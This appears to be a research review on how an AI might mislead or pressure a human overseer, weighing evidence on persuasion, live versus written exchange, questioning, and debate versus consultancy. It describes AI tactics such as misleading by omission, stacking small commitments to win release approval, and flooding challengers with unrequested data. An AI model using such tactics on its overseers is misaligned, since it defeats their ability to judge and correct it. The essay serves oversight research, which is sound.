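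Checking claims doesn't reveal what the AI left out. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) remarks that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". For example, the AI could truthfully report that the refund change passed 36 tests but not mention that it never tested a refund in a foreign currency. Every claim would check out, but the manager would still have the wrong impression.

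### What this means for written reports

A written exchange gives the manager time to think, but it doesn't limit the number of claims the AI can make. If a twenty-page report of 8,000 words were as dense with claims as the unrestricted AI's messages, it would contain about 150, four times as many as the chat. Persuasion may not keep rising at the same rate as claims are added, but there is evidence that more text makes people more confident even without a conversation.

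In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with an AI's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they are a reasonable stand-in for an overseer who knows less than the AI. In one experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though those answers were no more accurate.

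The same experiment suggests a remedy. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the AI's explanations opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, in line with the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. Shortening the explanations alone would mainly have lowered people's confidence. But the remedy depends on the AI reporting its uncertainty honestly, which an AI trying to mislead its overseer would have no reason to do.

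*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) tested AI models as the audience and found that longer arguments generally persuaded them more, especially on questions with a correct answer. If a manager asks a second AI to review a twenty-page report, the report's length may therefore sway the reviewer.

A sensible compromise would be to ask the AI for the ten claims the decision most depends on, each with a reference to the test log, and to keep the full report for looking things up. The AI would still choose the ten, but the manager could compare them with her own list of what might go wrong, which she should write before reading the AI's.

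### Does it matter whether the AI speaks?

Some overseers may soon talk to an AI aloud. There is good evidence that a spoken AI can change opinions, but hardly any on whether speech is more persuasive than text.

Frantzi and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 616 people, most of whom talked with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers either assigned the AI a position or gave it none, but never told it to persuade anyone. People in a control group only recorded their own views.

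On a scale from 0 to 10, opinions moved 0.96 towards "feminism has not gone far enough" when the AI was assigned that position, and 0.38 away from it when the AI was assigned the opposite one. They also moved 0.37 towards "not far enough" when the AI had no assigned position. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, these shifts are similar in size to those in the text experiments. But the topic, model and instructions were all different, and there was no text group for comparison.

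Moore and colleagues tested both speech and text, and in each format an AI moved opinions significantly further than a control conversation did (24 people used audio and 32 typed). They don't report a direct comparison of the two formats, and with groups this small they could have detected only a very large difference. Their numbers also imply a control group of only nine people. The audio group could see a transcript of the conversation, so they were reading as well as listening.

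An AI could be more or less persuasive in speech than in text. Speech is slow. The spoken conversations in the feminism experiment averaged 1,310 words, including both sides, while the unrestricted AI in the debater experiments typically wrote about 1,900 words per conversation by itself. If an AI persuades largely by presenting many facts, it has less room to do so in speech. But a listener can't look back at an earlier claim to check it against the latest one, and has no text to paste into a search.

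*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites two experiments with human communicators that offer some guidance. In one, political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. In the other, attentive, non-judgemental listening added nothing to the effect of a video conversation. A manager who prefers to speak with an AI should at least read a transcript before she decides.

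### Changing minds and getting people to act

All of this evidence on claims concerns opinions, but an overseer's job ends in an action, such as approving or stopping a release. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) tested whether what changes opinions also changes behaviour. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults chatted for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. To sign, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website.

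The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Where people said they had learned more, their opinions had moved further, but they were no more likely to sign.

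Samples of fifteen and eight data points are too small to rule out a moderate correlation. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Leading people through a series of small commitments raised signing by 20.6 points, and having them plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2. An AI that could combine all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7.

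The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who already had. The second group is like a manager who already thinks the refund change is probably safe but hasn't yet approved it. An AI could win her approval without giving her 37 facts. It could get her to agree that customers deserve quick refunds, then that the tests look good, and then ask what time she would like the release to start.

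A manager who will have to answer for a bad release is likely to be more careful than someone signing a petition, who risks almost nothing. Still, limiting how many claims the AI can make would do little against this kind of pressure, because none of those three steps requires it to state a new fact.

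## Do people give in more easily in live exchange than in delayed writing?

People sometimes give in more easily in live exchange. A seller with well-prepared arguments can get a better deal in a live chat than by email, and people are far more likely to grant a favour when asked in person than in writing. But evenly matched negotiators seem to concede less when they bargain live, and they quarrel more. All of this research concerns people dealing with other people, mostly over prices and small favours, so it is better evidence about pressure than about deception. It improves on most experiments on AI persuasion by recording what people agreed to rather than how they rated a statement.

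### Intricate arguments and the time to answer them

*At a loss for words* (Loewenstein, Morris and colleagues, 2005) proposes that negotiators can dominate a conversation with complex arguments prepared in advance, but only where both sides expect quick replies, because the other side has no time to work out a rebuttal and concedes instead.

To test this, they had people negotiate a sale by either instant messaging or email. Some sellers received intricate arguments in support of a competitive tactic, and others received simple ones. Nadler and Shestowsky write in *Negotiation, Information Technology, and the Problem of the Faceless Other* that the item for sale was a car and that the sellers knew more about it than the buyers.

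Sellers with intricate arguments got a larger share of the gains from a deal than sellers with simple ones when they negotiated over instant messaging, but not over email. If a seller would accept as little as $8,000 for a car and the buyer would pay up to $10,000, they have $2,000 in gains to divide, and a price of $9,500 gives the seller three quarters of it.

Loewenstein and colleagues also measured two steps that might link the arguments to the price. They coded the transcripts for how fully each seller carried out the competitive strategy, and buyers reported how much they had felt "at a loss". A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, supported the predicted sequence, in which intricate arguments helped sellers press their strategy, this left buyers at a loss, and buyers who felt at a loss gave more away. The last link is the weakest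 because the researchers measured that feeling but didn't control it. Paying too much may instead have led buyers to remember feeling lost.

An overseer is in a similar position to these buyers. Suppose the manager asks in a chat why the tests never interrupt a refund halfway through, and the AI immediately answers with four paragraphs on transaction locks and retry logic. She suspects something is wrong with the answer but can't say what, and it is her turn to write. If she replies the next morning instead, she may have remembered an earlier fault that the explanation doesn't cover, or asked the engineer who fixed it. Nadler and Shestowsky consider email an advantage for anyone whose counterpart has more information or expertise, because it leaves time to think, find out more and consult a colleague.

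The experiment doesn't show that email made buyers better judges of an argument. They may have seen through the intricate arguments, or they may have ignored them because they didn't have to answer quickly. To find out which happened, researchers would have to give some sellers true arguments and others false ones, and see which kind became less persuasive over email. An overseer who ignored difficult arguments would raise her threshold for accepting advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad (her d′).

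People can also be effective in writing once they learn what to write. On 23 May 2016, eBay Germany began letting buyers and sellers attach a message to a price offer on its desktop site, but not in its mobile app. Matthew Backus and colleagues compared the two and found that messages made bargaining 14% less likely to break down among those who used them. The effect took time to appear, and the wording of the messages suggests that regular users were learning how to bargain with them. An AI trained on the reactions of thousands of overseers would be like a very experienced seller.

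### Evenly matched negotiators

Live bargaining doesn't generally make people give in more easily. *Hot Versus Cool Behavioural Styles in Electronic Negotiations* (Pesendorfer and Koeszegi, 2006) compared 50 students who negotiated live for up to 45 minutes with 50 who wrote to each other over three weeks. Both groups used the same text-only system and played buyers and sellers of bicycle parts or pharmaceutical products. The researchers explained the case but suggested no strategy. People in both groups wrote about 380 words each, spread over 19 messages in the live group and five in the other.

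The researchers sorted everything the students wrote into categories of behaviour, such as making a concession or exerting pressure. For each behaviour, the table shows what share of each group devoted a larger proportion of their writing to it than the median participant did.

| Behaviour | Live | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Exerting pressure | 40% | 6% |
| Expressing negative emotion | 66% | 14% |
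| Mentioning another buyer or seller | 38% | 16% |
| Rejecting an offer | 62% | 38% |
| Making a concession | 38% | 60% |
| Providing information | 30% | 68% |

The live negotiators pushed harder and gave less ground. They also found the negotiation less friendly and were less satisfied with its outcome. Fourteen of the 25 live pairs reached an agreement, compared with 17 of the 25 other pairs, a difference that could be due to chance.

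This comparison has serious flaws as a test of speed. Pesendorfer and Koeszegi ran the two experiments almost two years apart, and half of the slower group were students in Taiwan, while the live group were all in Vienna. The live group also had a much tighter deadline, so it isn't clear whether the pace of the exchange or the shortage of time made them more combative. When the researchers left out the Taiwanese participants, most of the differences remained, but the difference in rejections was no longer significant.

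These results are compatible with those of Loewenstein and colleagues if quick exchange rewards whoever is better prepared. If only one side has good arguments ready, the other gives in, but if neither does, both keep arguing and neither concedes. This is only an inference from two quite different experiments. If it is right, quick exchange puts overseers at a disadvantage, because a capable AI will usually be better prepared.

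### Where live contact helps

Other comparisons of live and delayed negotiation contradict each other. Nadler and Shestowsky cite one experiment in which people who negotiated by computer split the profit more equally than people who met face to face, another in which email led to a less equal split, and a third that found no difference.

Roderick Swaab, Adam Galinsky and colleagues tried to resolve such contradictions with a meta-analysis, which Kellogg Insight's *Sight Over Sound* (2011) summarises. They proposed that the effect of seeing and hearing the other side depends on how willing people already are to cooperate. Sight and sound improved outcomes among strangers with a neutral attitude by helping them trust each other enough to share information. Sight and sound made no difference among people already inclined to cooperate, and worsened outcomes among people who had a history of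 conflict or were seeking personal gain.

This helps explain why the students in Vienna became so hostile. They had the pace of a live conversation without the faces and voices that help strangers get along. A text chat with an AI has the same combination.

The meta-analysis is hard to apply to oversight because it defines a good outcome as one that benefits both sides. An overseer has no reason to want an outcome that also benefits an AI that is misleading her. When she consults the AI, she doesn't know whether it is honest, so she can't tell whether extra trust would be useful or dangerous.

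A short personal conversation can build trust that carries over into a written negotiation. In *Schmooze or Lose*, Morris, Nadler and colleagues (2002) had half of their pairs talk briefly on the phone about personal matters before negotiating by email. These pairs felt more rapport, planned to be more trusting, and did better economically and socially than pairs who went straight to email. Putting a consultation in writing therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer will stay detached. A manager who chats with the AI all week may trust its formal report on Friday more than she realises.

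Too little trust is also harmful. *Cynicism in negotiation* examines markets where sellers know more than buyers, such as used cars and houses, and finds that communication can make buyers more sceptical even when scepticism costs them money. An overseer who distrusted everything the AI said because it knew more would similarly lose good advice.

### Asking in person and asking by email

Requests are a simpler test than negotiations because people either comply or they don't. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire. Some students asked face to face and others by email, with wording as similar as possible. The strangers complied 71.5% of the time in person and 2.1% of the time by email. Both groups of students had expected slightly more than half to agree.

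Much of this gap may arise because emails are easy to ignore, rather than because refusing is harder in person. A stranger approached on campus has to give some kind of answer, while someone who receives an email may never open it. Roghanizad and Bohns reduced this problem in their next experiment by asking people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1 to also correct a document without pay. About 78% agreed in person and 35% by email, so asking in person was now about twice as effective rather than 34 times. However, the 35% comes from an unusually willing minority, because only 44 of the 210 people who received the email completed the paid questionnaire.

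Refusing a request is awkward because it can imply something unflattering about the person asking, and most people dislike letting someone down. In the experiment with the $1 questionnaire, people said that refusing was more uncomfortable in person than by email. But the formats differed more in how much people trusted the person asking, and people also felt more empathy when asked in person, so embarrassment was probably only part of why they agreed.

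Roghanizad and Bohns later added phone and video calls to the comparison, in research with 490 people making requests and 1,490 people responding. *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom* (2021) describes how some participants asked five friends, through different channels, to help proofread half a page of text. Asking in person worked best, and video had no clear advantage over audio.

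According to the National Association of Realtors, phone and video requests were 86% more effective than emails, and in-person requests were 67% more effective than phone and video. Asking in person was therefore about three times as effective as email. This gap is far smaller than the 34-fold gap among strangers, probably because friends read each other's emails and already trust each other.

According to Toronto Metropolitan University's summary of the research, the people making the requests had expected the channel to make little or no difference. Someone designing an oversight process could easily make the same mistake and choose between a call and an email based on convenience.

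The phone results suggest that live contact makes people more likely to comply even when they can't see each other. These experiments didn't include live text chat, where people can't hear each other either, so they don't settle whether chat has the same effect. Chat may be little better than email at getting people to comply if a voice works by conveying warmth, but much better if people comply because someone is waiting for an answer.

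### Two requests in a row

Salespeople and fundraisers often make two requests in sequence. In the foot-in-the-door technique, they first make a small request that almost anyone would grant, then the real one. People who have said yes once come to see themselves as helpful or committed, so they tend to say yes again. In the door-in-the-face technique, the person asking starts with an excessive request, accepts the refusal, and then asks for what they actually wanted. The smaller request looks like a concession, and people feel they should make one in return.

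Delay affects the door-in-the-face and foot-in-the-door techniques differently. A meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe and Scott Hale (1998) found that door-in-the-face works better when the real request follows the refusal without delay. The real request feels like a concession only while the refusal is fresh. Foot-in-the-door relies on a change in how people see themselves, which can last longer. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser left about two weeks between the requests, and the technique still worked.

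An overnight wait would therefore protect the manager against only one of them. Suppose the AI proposes releasing the refund change to every customer at once, she refuses, and it suggests starting with 10% of customers. In a chat, she may feel that the AI has compromised. If she replies the next morning, she is more likely to ask whether a release to 10% is safe. But suppose she agrees on Monday to try the change on staff accounts and on Wednesday to include a few friendly customers. On Friday, the AI asks for "the next step". The days between requests don't help her, because they have given her time to get used to the idea that the release is going ahead.

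A record might help her more, because she can see the whole sequence in the thread. She could also write down on Monday what evidence she would need before a full release, then judge Friday's request against it.

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, leading people through small commitments was one of the more effective ways for an AI to get signatures. But each attempt took place within a single chat, so the results can't show whether small requests would still have an effect a few days later.

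### Fraud by phone and by email

Fraudsters also choose between live and delayed contact. A caller can answer doubts as they arise, and many people find it hard to hang up on someone. People reading an email have time to check the sender's address or ask a colleague. These differences might make people more likely to fall for fraudulent calls than fraudulent emails, though success rates for the two are hard to compare.

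The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. Suppose fraudsters send 1,000 emails, 300 people read them, and 15 comply. They also dial 1,000 numbers, 100 people pick up, and 10 comply. Email has the higher success rate per message sent or number dialed, at 1.5% against 1%. But among people who read the message or took the call, the phone has twice the success rate, at 10% against 5%. The second comparison is the relevant one for oversight, because an overseer's job is to read what the AI writes.

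The two kinds of fraud also tend to differ in their targets and in what the criminal asks for. A criminal can send the same email to a million people, but has to be choosier about whom to call. Clicking on a link is a smaller step than transferring money, so falling for a simulated phishing email isn't the same kind of compliance as falling for a fraudulent call from "the bank". Reports from victims miss everyone who is too ashamed to come forward or hasn't noticed the fraud.

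Experiments could solve some of these problems, but they are hard to arrange. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, point out that studies that deceive people need the consent of everyone involved, including ethics boards and IT departments, which can deter researchers. Roghanizad and Bohns's compliance rates come from controlled experiments, but their requests were honest and the favours harmless.

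Research on fraud shows that people who have time to check a message don't always use it. Montañez and colleagues conclude from their review that people are more susceptible when they have a heavy workload, are under stress, pay less attention or know little about the subject. An alarming email can absorb readers so much that they overlook a suspicious address. The researchers also suggest that people may become more likely to download malware as they work through an inbox. A manager who opens the AI's report at the end of a long day and approves the release two minutes later gets no benefit from having been able to wait.

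Montañez and colleagues also conclude that the rarer such attacks are, the more susceptible people become. This is a problem for any overseer of a mostly honest AI, whatever the format. After 200 accurate reports, the manager has little practice in spotting a misleading one and little reason to expect one.

### When the other party is an AI

An AI can leave an overseer too little time to rebut its arguments. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, someone had to prepare the sellers' intricate arguments for them, but an AI can produce a new one for every objection, usually within seconds. An overseer who has to follow a long technical answer while thinking of the next question is likely to feel at a loss, as the buyers in that experiment did.

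However, she can leave the chat open for an hour, read the test logs and come back with a better question without seeming rude, because the AI isn't waiting for her reply the way a person would. People can pause like this to some extent with each other too. Jared Curhan, who studies negotiation at MIT, told Quartz that negotiators in his research used silence to think and prepare, not necessarily to intimidate the other side.

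The overseer can therefore turn a live chat with an AI into a delayed written exchange whenever she wants. She may not think to do this, because people are used to answering chat messages quickly. A simple rule would help, such as never approving a release in the same sitting as the chat. But the extra time wouldn't be enough if she lacked the knowledge to find the flaw.

People are likely to feel less embarrassed about refusing an AI, because saying no to it doesn't let anybody down or cast doubt on a person's honesty. Emily Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, suggests that people agree to more in person because it is awkward to refuse someone to their face and because they feel closer to someone they have met. An AI has little to gain if awkwardness is the main reason, but a friendly AI may keep some of the advantage if closeness matters more, especially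 if it speaks.

The people around the AI can also make it embarrassing to refuse. If the developer who has spent a month on the refund change is sitting in on the consultation, refusing the AI's request means disappointing him in person. The manager would find it easier to refuse if she consulted the AI alone and sent him her decision in writing.

Overseers also benefit from not facing a person, because asking an AI to explain something for the third time is much less embarrassing than asking a senior engineer. An overseer who feels free to say "I still don't understand" is in a better position than the buyers who made concessions because they couldn't think of an answer.

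The foot-in-the-door technique seems more likely to work for an AI than door-in-the-face, because it depends on how people see their own earlier decisions. Door-in-the-face depends partly on people feeling that they owe the other side something, and it isn't obvious that they feel this towards software.

The students who negotiated live in Vienna irritated each other and also conceded less, perhaps partly because they were annoyed. An AI can stay polite and patient however often an overseer objects, so an overseer in a live chat might have less reason to resist than the students did, while facing a better-prepared opponent.

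## Does it help to question the AI, or to hear another AI argue against it?

Questioning an AI can reveal things its report leaves out, but in the most recent experiment, people who questioned a single AI became more confident without becoming more accurate. In the main results of four experiments published between 2023 and 2026, people who followed a debate between two experts were nine or ten percentage points more accurate than people who questioned one adviser. Those who followed a debate were still wrong quite often, especially when they could not check what either side told them.

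If the AI's report on the refund change leaves out foreign currencies, the manager can ask which currencies it tested. The AI then has to admit the gap, dodge the question or lie, and the test log could expose a lie.

However, she has to think of currencies first. An overseer who knows less than the AI will mostly ask about problems she already has in mind. The AI can also tell from her questions what worries her and what doesn't, for example after she asks three about refunds that fail halfway.

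A challenge is informative only if an AI that is wrong responds differently from one that is right. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI is right about the change being safe. She challenges it, and it stands by its answer. If it would do so 90% of the time when right and 85% of the time when wrong, the chance that it is right becomes

0.7 × 0.90 / (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.71

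so she has learned almost nothing. If it would stand by a wrong answer only half the time, the chance rises to 81%. An AI that backs down whenever anyone objects is no more useful, because it gives up its right answers along with its wrong ones.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues, examined how an AI responds when professionals challenge it. According to Walsh's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check GPT-4's work on a business problem, in which they had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the sample at 244 consultants, probably the larger group that these 72 came from.

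The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the AI's persuasive tactics into appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, first with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it combined all three kinds of appeal. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 flooded people with data and analyses they hadn't requested. This is worrying because AI seems to be most persuasive when it uses facts.

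A record of the AI's replies can't show whether challenging it made anyone's decision worse. That would require comparing the consultants who challenged it with similar consultants who read the same recommendation and didn't push back. The cause of the escalation is also unclear, because a weak answer may both lead people to push harder and leave the AI with little to offer except rhetoric.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. He also argues that an AI asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, as a person would. This suggests that asking "Can you justify this?" is likely to produce more arguments for the same conclusion. A manager could instead ask "What did you not test?" or "What result would show that this is unsafe?" to seek information they don't already have.

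### Do questions expose lies?

Research on lying between people gives little support to the idea that asking more questions is enough to detect deception. *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect* (Levine and McCornack, 2001) discusses a repeated finding that people who probe a speaker become no better at detecting lies (their d′ in signal detection terms stays about the same), but more likely to think the speaker is honest (their threshold for believing someone falls).

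Questions work better when the questioner has evidence and withholds it at first. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), by Maria Hartwig and colleagues, 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who either had or hadn't committed a staged theft. Some had been taught to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given a full account, so that a liar would be likely to contradict what the interviewer already knew. They judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the trainees who hadn't been taught this.

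The manager could copy this by reading the test log and asking the AI what the log shows before mentioning that she has read it. But the AI has probably read the log too, so it can avoid lies that the log would expose. The technique would be more useful with evidence the AI hasn't seen, such as the result of a test that a colleague ran separately.

### One adviser, or two who disagree

Researchers test questioning with a format called consultancy. A judge sees a question and two possible answers, one of which is right. The experimenters give an adviser one answer to defend, and half the time it is the wrong one. The adviser has information the judge lacks, usually a text the judge can't read. The judge questions the adviser for a few rounds and then chooses an answer.

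Debate adds a second AI adviser that has the same information and defends the other answer, and each adviser can attack what the other said. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the format in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their overseers. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what the second adviser can add. In a science fiction story, an alien ship has captured some humans, and the question is what the ship cares about most. The right answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

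A judge who can't read the story might have only one adviser, who argues that the ship's masters are bounty hunters. The adviser quotes the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argues that only a bounty hunter would care. When the judge asks whether the story mentions bounty hunters, the adviser concedes that it doesn't use the term, but quotes a line that compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. Both quotations are genuine, and the judge may well find the argument plausible.

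An opponent then joins and quotes another of the ship's lines: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." This gives the judge a different view of the evidence. She would have struggled to get the line by asking questions because she didn't know it existed.

The opponent can also say that no bounty hunter appears in the story. The opponent can't prove this with a quotation, but the first adviser could disprove it with one, so the first adviser's failure to do so gives the judge some evidence that the opponent is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this is why the debaters in their experiment relied less on quotations than the consultants did.

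### Experiments with human judges, 2022 to 2024

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit from hearing both sides. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which was on the screen but too long to read in that time. Some workers also got short excerpts chosen by writers who had read the story, and others got the excerpts plus a written argument for each answer. The workers could not ask questions. The excerpts made them more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect.

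Parrish and colleagues thought the arguments might have failed because neither side responded to the other. For their two-turn experiment, they commissioned counter-arguments, kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also saw both rounds of arguments, a difference that could be due to chance. Encouraging judges to abstain when unsure didn't make the arguments more useful.

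In both experiments, the judges could look at the story themselves, so the arguments took time away from examining the evidence. These experiments resemble the situation of a manager who has the test logs open more closely than the later experiments do.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely. Their 19 participants, most from New York University's debate team, served as both experts and judges. The judges wrote questions or comments after each round and decided when to stop, losing a small part of their score for every extra round. Experts could quote limited amounts of the story, and the software highlighted exact quotes. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, while consultancies averaged four.

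Judges in consultancies did much better with honest advisers than with dishonest ones, who fooled them 40% of the time. If half the advisers were honest, judges must have believed about 88% of those to reach 74% accuracy overall. These rates give a d′ of 1.4, where d′ measures how well judges tell honesty from dishonesty, separately from any bias towards believing what they hear. In debate, the equivalent rates for either debater are 84% and 16%, which give a d′ of 2.0. The judges in consultancies were also biased towards believing the adviser.

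When GPT-4 played the experts, the advantage of debate disappeared, with 78% accuracy for debate and 80% for consultancy. Judges who questioned GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were clumsy and easy to spot. An overseer in 2023 might have concluded that questioning an AI works well, when it worked well only because that AI was bad at deceiving people.

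A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. They made it more persuasive by having it write 16 drafts of each argument and using another instance of the model to pick the most convincing. After training and a test, they selected 21 of 30 human judges. The judges couldn't read the stories but could see which quotations were genuine. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help.

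In Khan and colleagues' study, some judges could question the debaters between rounds while others read a finished transcript, and both groups were equally accurate. The researchers found this surprising, because a question lets a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. One possible explanation is that the opposing debater already raises the most useful objections, since it has read the story and the judge hasn't.

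Questions may matter more when there is only one adviser, a format called consultancy. In a further test by Khan and colleagues with AI models as judges, extra rounds of questioning made consultancy more accurate, because advisers defending the wrong answer became less convincing, but didn't improve debate. However, making the advisers in consultancy more persuasive made the AI judges less accurate, while making debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

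### Newer experiments

By 2025, researchers had begun testing these formats on real-world claims that people already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether or not they were right.

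*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much more capable AI than those in the earlier experiments. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One asked whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research into them. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate or questioned a single AI for three rounds, and answered again. They weren't allowed to look anything up.

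Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028). It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people who questioned a single AI, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence rose less with debate, from 58 to 68.

The final scores alone are weak evidence, because groups of this size could differ by nine points through chance. The debate group also started with more wrong answers and so had more room to improve. It is more revealing to look at who changed their minds:

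| | Read a debate | Questioned one AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who started with the right answer | 38 | 41 |
| Of these, switched to the wrong one | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| People who started with the wrong answer | 54 | 39 |
| Of these, switched to the right one | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |

Debate corrected mistakes no more often than a single AI did. Its advantage was that it rarely talked people out of a right answer. For an overseer worried about manipulation, that matters more than correcting mistakes. For example, a manager who correctly suspects a bug needs a format in which a persuasive AI can't easily talk her out of her suspicion.

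Asking questions also seems to have given people very little protection against the single AI. Of the 80 participants, 34 changed their answer. If the AI disagreed with about half of them, and people switched only to follow it, then about 34 of those 40 adopted its answer. This is only an estimate, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few probing questions will expose a capable AI arguing for something false.

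The judges in Carro and colleagues' study were at a disadvantage. They were members of the public, the AI's arguments in the debates were limited to 100 words, and a quick search would have settled many of the questions. In one debate, the AI defending the false claim about supersonic flights argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Looking up Concorde would have revealed the problem with this argument. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and didn't have experts check them.

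The next table compares the set-ups of the experiments described so far, apart from the one on COVID-19.

| Experiment | Judges | Limits | Questions from judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | 90 seconds, with the story on screen | No | Higher with excerpts, no clear effect of arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | 5 minutes per judgement, with the story on screen | No | 74.8% without arguments, 72.2% with them |
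| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 19 people, mostly student debaters | Judge decides when to stop, with a penalty per round | Yes | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 21 trained judges | 3 rounds, 900 words | In some versions | Debate 88%, consultancy 78%, unaided 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 members of the public | 3 rounds | In consultancy only | Debate 57.6%, consultancy 48.8% |

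### An opponent or a quotation?

Judges in debates heard an opposing debater and, in some experiments, saw quotations that software had verified. Either could have helped them. An overseer could have one without the other, so it is useful to know how much each contributes.

Michael and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that an opponent helps, because consultants could use verified quotations too. Judges saw more of the story in consultancies (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% in debates) but still did worse. The evidence they saw was genuine, but a dishonest consultant had chosen it. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues also found this to be the most common cause of error in consultancy.

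Verified quotations seem to help even without an opponent. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, excerpts improved accuracy without any accompanying arguments. Khan and colleagues tested quotations separately from arguments, though only with AI models as judges. In both debate and consultancy, the judges were most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. The side with the wrong answer could mislead judges more easily in its own words than through quotations.

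That result suggests that even a manager who likes to have things explained to her should look at the relevant lines of the test log before she reads the AI's explanation. But human judges may need the explanation more than AI judges do, particularly if the log is hard to read.

Carro and colleagues' debates had no system for verifying quotations, and people still improved, so an opponent can help without one. But their accuracy was only 57.6% on two-answer questions, where guessing would get 50%. Among everyone who had read a debate on the question they were judging, including people who later discussed it with others, even those at least 75% confident were right only 74% of the time. In Khan and colleagues' debates, where judges read a finished transcript with verified quotations, the figure was 94%. The judges and questions were very different, so verified quotations probably explain only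 part of the gap.

It is less clear whether the two sides need to respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge hears an advocate for each answer but the advocates don't rebut each other. When each advocate gets only one turn, the two formats look identical to the judge. Even then, AI judges were more accurate when the advocates had been trained to win debates than when they had been trained as consultants. Some of the benefit of an opponent may therefore come from how developers train the AI, and an overseer wouldn't get that part by telling two ordinary chatbots to disagree.

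Checking quotations and hearing an opponent also guard against different kinds of deception. Software can catch an invented quotation, but it would pass everything the adviser said about rabbits and displeased masters. An opponent can supply the line the adviser left out, but Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, the side with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who can't read the original would have no way to tell.

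### When an opponent doesn't help

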